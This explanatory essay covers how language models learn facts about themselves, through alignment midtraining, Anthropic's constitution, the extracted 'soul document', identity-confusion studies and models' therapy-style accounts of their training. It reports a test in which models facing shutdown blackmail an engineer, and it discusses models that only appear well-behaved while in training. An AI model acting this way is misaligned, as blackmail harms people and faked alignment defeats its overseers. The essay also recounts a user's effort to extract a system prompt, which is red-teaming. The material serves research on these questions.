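Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, argue that pretraining gives a model a picture of what an "AI assistant" is like, and that fine-tuning then trains it to act as one. Most examples of chatbots in the pretraining data show them behaving well, but experts often write about how easily users can trick chatbots into breaking their rules, and sometimes about AI systems that cheat or seek power. At the start of fine-tuning, a model could therefore fill in the assistant character as either well-behaved or only appearing well-behaved while its developers are training it.

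Both characters would give the same answers during training, so training couldn't favor one over the other. Brazilek and Tidmarsh add that a much more capable model might classify itself as a superintelligent AI, and that most text about superintelligent AI is about its dangers. None of their experiments test this argument, but they cite an earlier Anthropic study in which questions about the model itself activated an internal feature for AI escaping human control.

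They did test a narrower claim, that a model is more likely to adopt a trait when documents attribute it to AI systems. They generated two sets of 5,400 documents in favor of animal welfare and trained a copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on each. One set did not mention AI, and the other repeated an invented finding, attributed to researchers at Berkeley, that AI assistants come to care about animals and other non-human beings as a result of ordinary assistant training. They then asked each copy 26 questions, for example about how a city should move a colony of foxes, and another language model graded the answers for concern about animals. The copy trained on the claim about AI scored noticeably higher.

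This fits the idea that the model applied the claim to itself, but the two sets also differed in other ways. The second set described AI systems recommending welfare-conscious approaches, which is close to what the test asked the model to do. If the model had linked the trait to its identity as an assistant, reminding it of that identity should have strengthened the trait. Telling the model it was a helpful, harmless and honest assistant raised the score slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

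The effect of the documents also faded. In another experiment, a copy trained on animal-welfare documents scored 77%, and a copy trained on questions with compassionate answers scored 40%. After 2,500 ordinary fine-tuning examples, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both copies scored about 52%. The documents contained far more text than the answers, which may partly explain the early advantage.

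In *Alignment Pretraining*, the effect of the documents lasted through millions of fine-tuning examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the effect was less durable in their work because they added their documents to a model that had already been fine-tuned. That was true of their experiment with the compassionate answers, but ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced the effect in their experiment with the two sets of documents, which started with a model that had not been fine-tuned. The amount of text may also explain the difference, since they used a few thousand documents and *Alignment Pretraining* used billions of tokens.

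### Documents Anthropic wrote about Claude

A model can't learn what its own developer intended from general text about AI, but the developer can write that down and train the model on it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document of this kind, *Claude's Constitution*, and said it uses the document at several stages of training. It is more than 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). According to its preface, the primary audience is Claude. Amanda Askell, an Anthropic employee, wrote most of the document, and several Claude models contributed.

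The constitution describes Claude's situation and the values Anthropic wants it to have, with the reasons for them. Claude models use the constitution to generate training data for later Claude models, including documents that teach its content, conversations where it might be relevant, and rankings of possible answers.

In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this method in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave as it describes, then gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training. They then placed the models in a fictional company where each model learns that staff are about to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer responsible. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic first wrote about this scenario, so they couldn't have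 learned about it then.

The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 65% of trials without the documents and stories, and in 19% with them. Many of the stories showed only ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In another experiment, the improvement from constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and the researchers don't fully understand why the documents work.

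Models recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less when they trained on documents than when they trained on conversations with the same content. The researchers turned each document into a conversation in which a user asked the assistant about its values and the assistant answered with the information in the document. They suggest that a model learns facts about the world mainly from documents, so it treats a new document as information. A conversation may instead teach it that the assistant tends to make things up when users ask about its values.

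The documents came in several styles. Some described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others described what Claude prefers or how it tends to behave "empirically". Documents of the latter kind are predictions worded as observations, because the researchers wrote them before the model that trains on them existed. The training is supposed to make them true.

A model could learn to recite the constitution without behaving as it describes. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened only to a limited extent, because the models that knew the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about their values and blackmailed less often. But those models differed mainly in how many documents they had trained on, and more documents could have improved recall and behavior independently. The researchers also report that reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution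 without improving the answers to open questions.

They also found that the same model answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't fully identify with Claude. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Berglund and colleagues had distinguished between knowing facts about a chatbot and knowing that one is that chatbot. Even a model whose developer trained it at length on documents about itself seems to recognize only partly that they describe it.

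### A long text reproduced from training

A few weeks before Anthropic published the constitution, a user named Richard Weiss got an earlier version of it out of Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes his account. Weiss was trying to make the new model reveal its system message, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. He knew that earlier Claude models often invented parts of theirs, but Opus 4.5 sometimes included a section called "soul overview" that seemed unusually specific. He had the model generate its answer ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthesis. He eventually obtained a text of about 14,000 tokens.

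The repetition was a reason to take the text seriously. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens, and the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model gave the expected token a probability of 0.99 every time, it would produce the whole passage without a deviation only about once in 23,000 attempts:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

When tokens are sampled at random, a model has to be almost certain of nearly every token to repeat a long passage ten times. Such certainty is common for memorized text and rare for invented text. But if the software always picks the most probable token, even an invented text comes out the same each time. According to Gizmodo, Reddit users also got snippets with identical wording, which is better evidence because they were working separately.

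In a statement that Willison reproduces, Askell confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but most were faithful. She also said that Anthropic staff had called the document the "soul doc" and that Claude had picked up on the name. In January, Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) identified the constitution as the document that had gone by this name.

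The model had therefore reproduced a long training document about itself quite accurately. This shows that the document's wording was in its weights, as with the memorized passages from books and web pages, but not that the model remembered being trained on it. The model wrongly presented the text as part of its system message, the same kind of mistake that patients with source amnesia make. Weiss had been asking for the system message, so his question may have suggested that answer. Weiss, not the model, worked out that the text probably came from training, and Askell confirmed it from the company's own knowledge.

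The name "soul" looks more like information about the document's history, because it was an informal name inside the company. But Claude could have learned it from any training text that used it, just as a person can know a law's nickname without remembering the debate in which it got the name.

A reproduced document can also be out of date. The version from Opus 4.5 describes Anthropic's mission as developing AI that is safe, beneficial and understandable, while the version published in January describes it as ensuring that the world gets safely through the transition to transformative AI. A model trained on the first version may keep using the old wording.

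### What a description from the developer is worth

Developers can tell a model some things in writing that it could hardly learn any other way. Fine-tuning can make a model refuse a certain kind of request, for example, but the changes to the weights don't include an explanation of why the developer wanted this, which a document can provide. Anthropic has reasons to describe Claude both accurately and favorably, since in one document it lists models' limited knowledge of themselves among the likely causes of unsafe behavior and also calls Claude central to its commercial success.

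Training can also make these descriptions true, as the fall in blackmail suggests, and the model's account of itself is then accurate even though it came from a text. Because the constitution is public, an outsider can check whether Claude's answer about its values repeats it.

But Anthropic trains Claude to know the document whether or not the rest of the training works, so a model whose training had failed might describe itself in the same way. Suppose that 98% of the models that had taken on the intended values would say they would never undermine human oversight, and that 95% of the models that had not would say so too. Someone who is 80% sure that the training worked starts with odds of 4 to 1. After hearing the answer, the odds are:

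4 × (0.98 / 0.95) ≈ 4.13

That is a probability of about 80.5%, so they have learned almost nothing from the answer. The percentages are invented, but a fine-tuned model can give harmful answers while describing itself as safe, as the Qwen model trained on bad legal advice did.

Anthropic makes a similar point about the constitution, asking readers to remember the "gap between intention and reality". A description of what a model should be like is good evidence of what its developer wanted. A model's answer that matches the description is evidence about the model only if the model would have answered differently had the training failed. The difference between the answers about "Claude" and about "you" suggests that some questions test this better than others. A model that answers both in line with the constitution has passed a slightly harder test, though a developer could train it to pass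 that one too.

Tests of behavior have the same weakness if they resemble the training. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after Anthropic trained it on invented scenarios similar to the test. In other kinds of situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

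## What models say about who made them and how

A developer can tell a model its name and its maker in one sentence, so these should be among the easiest facts for a model to report about itself. Some models still name the wrong company. Others, when a user asks about their past, describe their training as something they lived through.

### The wrong company

In 2023, users noticed that Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, seemed to say that OpenAI had developed it. When one user asked for technical details, it gave a link to an OpenAI page. Some people suspected iFlytek of selling ChatGPT under another name. The company denied this and said that models trained on the same public data, including OpenAI links, can give similar answers. Google's chatbot Bard told a user in Chinese that the search company Baidu had developed it, and repeated this when the user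 switched to English.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, collected such cases, called the problem identity confusion, and sorted the errors into six kinds:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-identification | GPT-4 calls itself GPT-3 |
| Reference | A model gives the link to another company's service |
| Capabilities | A general chatbot claims it can diagnose illnesses |
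| Profile | A model describes itself wrongly or only vaguely |
| Relationship | A model claims a tie to a company that has nothing to do with it |
| Creation | A model names the wrong creator |

They tested 27 models from 2019 to 2024 with 77 questions, including questions in Chinese for models from English-speaking countries and the reverse. Another language model classified the answers. Seven of the 27 models made at least one kind of error, and naming the wrong creator accounted for 63% of the errors. The models almost never called themselves by another model's name or gave another company's link. The researchers think companies had already fixed these faults because the faults had attracted so much attention. By then Spark answered every question about its identity with the same correct introduction. The total of seven is hard to interpret because the study counted vague descriptions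 as errors along with false ones.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the confused models were copies of other companies' models. They gave the models questions from a public collection and measured how often each one used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The distance between two models was:

distance = √((p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …)

Here p₁ and q₁ are the two models' percentages for the first part of speech, p₂ and q₂ those for the second, and so on. If one model's words are 30% nouns, 20% verbs and 50% everything else, and another's are 33%, 16% and 51%, the distance is √(9 + 16 + 1), or about 5.1. Versions of the same model were usually close together. The confused models differed clearly from one another and from the models they claimed to be, so the researchers concluded that the answers were made up.

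This is reasonable evidence against the simplest suspicion, that a company had put its own label on someone else's model. But the method is rough, since some models from different companies looked alike on one set of questions and different on another. The test also leaves out a third possibility, that a model trained on many of ChatGPT's answers, learned from them to say that OpenAI made it, and still used nouns and verbs in its own proportions.

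In the same study's survey of 208 people, 30% thought the most likely cause of such errors was that the model had plagiarized another model, and 49% said the errors made them disappointed in the company that made the model.

### Indirect questions

By 2026, many models gave the right name when users asked directly. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, therefore asked indirectly, for example inside a fictional situation or an image. They tested 16 models, running ten conversations for each of 12 prompts, or nine prompts for models that can't process images. If a model avoided the question, another model asked up to three follow-ups, each more direct than the last.

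Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each conversation and chose one of four verdicts: the right identity, a wrong one stated directly, a wrong one stated as a guess or as part of a role-play, or no clear identity. This gave two error rates:

strict rate = direct wrong claims / all conversations

lenient rate = (direct wrong claims + indirect wrong claims) / all conversations

The strict rates ranged from 0% to 82%. MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest, and its lenient rate was 96%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus had a strict rate of 74%, and StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash had one of 66%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano, xAI's Grok-4.1-fast and Meta's Llama 3.3 had rates close to zero. The models that misidentified their maker mostly claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had made them.

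These figures come from prompts designed to produce errors and follow-ups that pressed a model to commit itself when it had avoided the question, so a user who asks MiniMax-M2.5 who made it won't necessarily get a false answer four times out of five. A conversation with both a right and a direct wrong claim counted as wrong. Krishna and Jain checked some of the verdicts by hand and found that Gemini was inconsistent about which wrong claims were direct, so the strict rates are less reliable than the lenient ones. No human labeled the full set.

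The differences between versions are harder to dismiss, since the prompts were the same. The strict rate fell from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI. Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had more training on their identity, but they couldn't confirm this. If they are right, a developer can largely stop a model from giving the wrong name without changing the data that taught it that name, and a model that names its maker correctly may also have learned from another company's model.

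### Transcripts and instructions

Pretraining text contains the names of many AI companies. People have been posting conversations with ChatGPT online since late 2022, and in many of them the assistant says that OpenAI made it. Suppose a model's pretraining data contain 100 passages in which a chatbot names its maker, and 90 of them name OpenAI. The model reaches the lowest loss on those passages by giving "OpenAI" a probability of 90%, whichever company is training it. An OpenAI model that gave the cutoff date of the much older GPT-3.5 may have learned that date from pretraining text too.

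Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually larger model, could also lead a model to name the wrong maker. Some of those answers may include the larger model's name, which the new model would then learn. Krishna and Jain treat their results as a possible sign of distillation but describe the evidence as correlational. A model may wrongly say that Anthropic made it because it trained on conversations copied onto the web or because it trained on thousands of answers from another company's model, and an outsider can't tell which happened from the wrong name alone.

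Developers correct the name a model gives itself through fine-tuning, documents written about the model, or instructions at the start of a conversation. While studying whether models favor themselves, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*) found by accident how much can depend on the instructions. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o strongly preferred its own name to its rivals' when it matched names with good and bad words. The preference vanished when the researchers used the API, through which software sends requests to a model. The website's instructions apparently began by telling the model that it was ChatGPT, and the API requests contained no such line.

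The researchers then asked models through the API questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which both answer without a separate reasoning stage, replied that they were Claude 2.0. The question falsely assumed that they were Claude, and neither model had an instruction that contradicted this.

The researchers tested how easily a name could be supplied by adding one line to the instructions that gave either the model's real name or a rival's. The model then had to match each word in a list that included "I", "mine" and "they" with one of the two names. The table shows how often it linked its real name with itself.

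| Model and rival | Instructions gave the real name | Instructions gave the rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with Gemini as the rival | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, with Claude as the rival | 99% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT as the rival | 81% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Claude as the rival | 77% | 4% |

The models' preference for "their own" name also changed with the instructions, even when the name was Kingo, a model that doesn't exist. Mentioning a name wasn't enough, since "You are not ChatGPT" did not make the models favor ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence that the models adopted an identity, but the models may just have been following an instruction, as they would if a user asked them to play a character. Either way, the name came from a line of text in the context window, so the difference hardly matters for a question about who made a model.

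### Training as a childhood

Users can look up which company made a model, but a model's account of what its training was like is much harder to check. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for such accounts. They told each model that it was a psychotherapy client and that the researcher was its therapist. They then asked questions from a clinic's published list, about early experiences, unresolved conflicts, self-criticism, work and the future, and reassured the model that it was safe and heard. Afterwards the models filled in standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, shame and other conditions.

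Gemini compared pretraining to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once". It called reinforcement learning its adolescence, with "Strict Parents", and said, "I learned to fear the loss function". It said safety testers had won its trust and then tried to trick it, which it called "gaslighting on an industrial scale". Grok talked about its early years and said fine-tuning had left it with a lingering caution. ChatGPT was more guarded and spoke mostly about the strain of having to refuse people it was supposed to help. Claude declined to be the client and said it had no feelings or inner experience to report.

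Gemini also claimed "a specific memory" of a 100-billion-dollar error that had changed its personality. The error was real, but an earlier model made it. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion. The Gemini 3 models in the study did not exist until more than two years later. Newspapers around the world covered the episode, so a model could easily have learned about it from the web. The rest of the story could also have come from public text, since pretraining, reinforcement learning and adversarial testing are publicly documented, and novels and memoirs show how people talk about a hard childhood.

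Andrey Kormilitzin, a researcher at Oxford, made a similar objection. According to *¿Y si la IA también necesitara terapia?*, by the Mexican broadcaster TV Azteca, he attributed the answers to the many psychological texts and therapy transcripts in the training data, while Khadangi thought the answers' consistency suggested that training had produced a central model of the self.

In July 2026, Khadangi and colleagues published a revised version with four new experiments, covering 525 conversations. They counted recurring themes in the answers, such as training, evaluation, constraint, shame and fear of replacement, without knowing which condition each answer came from. Starting a new conversation for every question hardly changed the overall number of themes, so the models weren't simply building on their earlier answers. Contradicting the story partway through didn't reduce the themes either,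 though the researchers acknowledge that their correction mentioned training and punishment, which may have prompted more talk of both. The themes also appeared when they replaced therapy with a performance review. They conclude that role-play can't fully explain the results and that the models consistently tend to describe themselves in terms of these conflicts. They don't claim that the models suffer.

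Their last experiment gives the best reason to doubt that the emotional part of the story is stable. They kept the questions the same, changed only the interviewer's manner, and ended each conversation with the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more counts as at least moderate anxiety.

| Interviewer's manner | Average anxiety score | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
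|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapist who reframes each answer | 14.0 | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Declines to discuss feelings | 0.00 | 0.27 | 2.74 |

With a neutral interviewer, the anxiety almost disappeared, although the models recognized the questionnaire in every conversation. They still talked about training and constraints, but a model can hardly answer questions about its past and its limits without mentioning them, and almost any text about chatbots would supply that material. The themes that persisted when the interviewer changed are therefore mostly true of language models in general.

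Khadangi and colleagues point out that no prompt described training as traumatic, which answers the simplest form of the objection that the questions were leading. But a therapist who asks a client about unresolved conflicts assumes that there are some. Even when each question started a new conversation, the model was asked for autobiography, in either a therapy session or an ordinary interview.

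Both kinds of error resemble confabulation, in which a person with a memory disorder gives a false account of their past without meaning to deceive anyone. A retired man in hospital may say that he spent the morning at the office. His account is plausible, and he may not notice that it fills a gap in his memory. GPT-4o likewise gave a definite version number when a question assumed it was Claude, and Gemini gave a detailed history when a therapist asked for one. The comparison is imperfect because the man's story usually contains misplaced pieces of his own life, whereas GPT-4o was never Claude. The man could also once remember his past, while a language model never had memories of its training. And nobody has shown that a model believes its account in the way he believes his. Claude's refusal suggests that training can also teach a model not to make up an answer.

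### Checks a reader can run

A single answer is weak evidence, so each of these checks needs several fresh conversations. A model that names the wrong company 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of naming the right one in all ten of ten conversations (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03).

A reader can test whether a model gets its developer's name from its instructions by asking who made it with the instructions left empty, either through an API or by running a downloadable model. Some downloadable models come with a default instruction that contains the name, so it helps to check for one first. If the model no longer gives the right name, the instructions were supplying it. If it still does, the name is probably in the weights, most likely because the developer put it in the training text.

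A model may name a different maker when asked in another language. Its developer may have written most of its identity examples in one language, while the pretraining text in another often mentions a different company's chatbot. This could explain why Bard named Baidu when asked in Chinese. It helps to test each language in a new conversation, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

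A reader can test what a model says about its origins by asking questions with a false premise. The reader can ask which version of a rival's product it is, then ask the same about a product that doesn't exist. If the model accepts both, its agreement to the right name would mean little. To test its account of training, the reader can ask what it found hardest about a stage that never took place, such as a month of training on shipping records. If it describes that month as vividly as it describes reinforcement learning, vividness is no reason to believe its account of reinforcement learning. The invented stage should be plausible, because a model may reject an absurd one just from knowing how companies usually train models.
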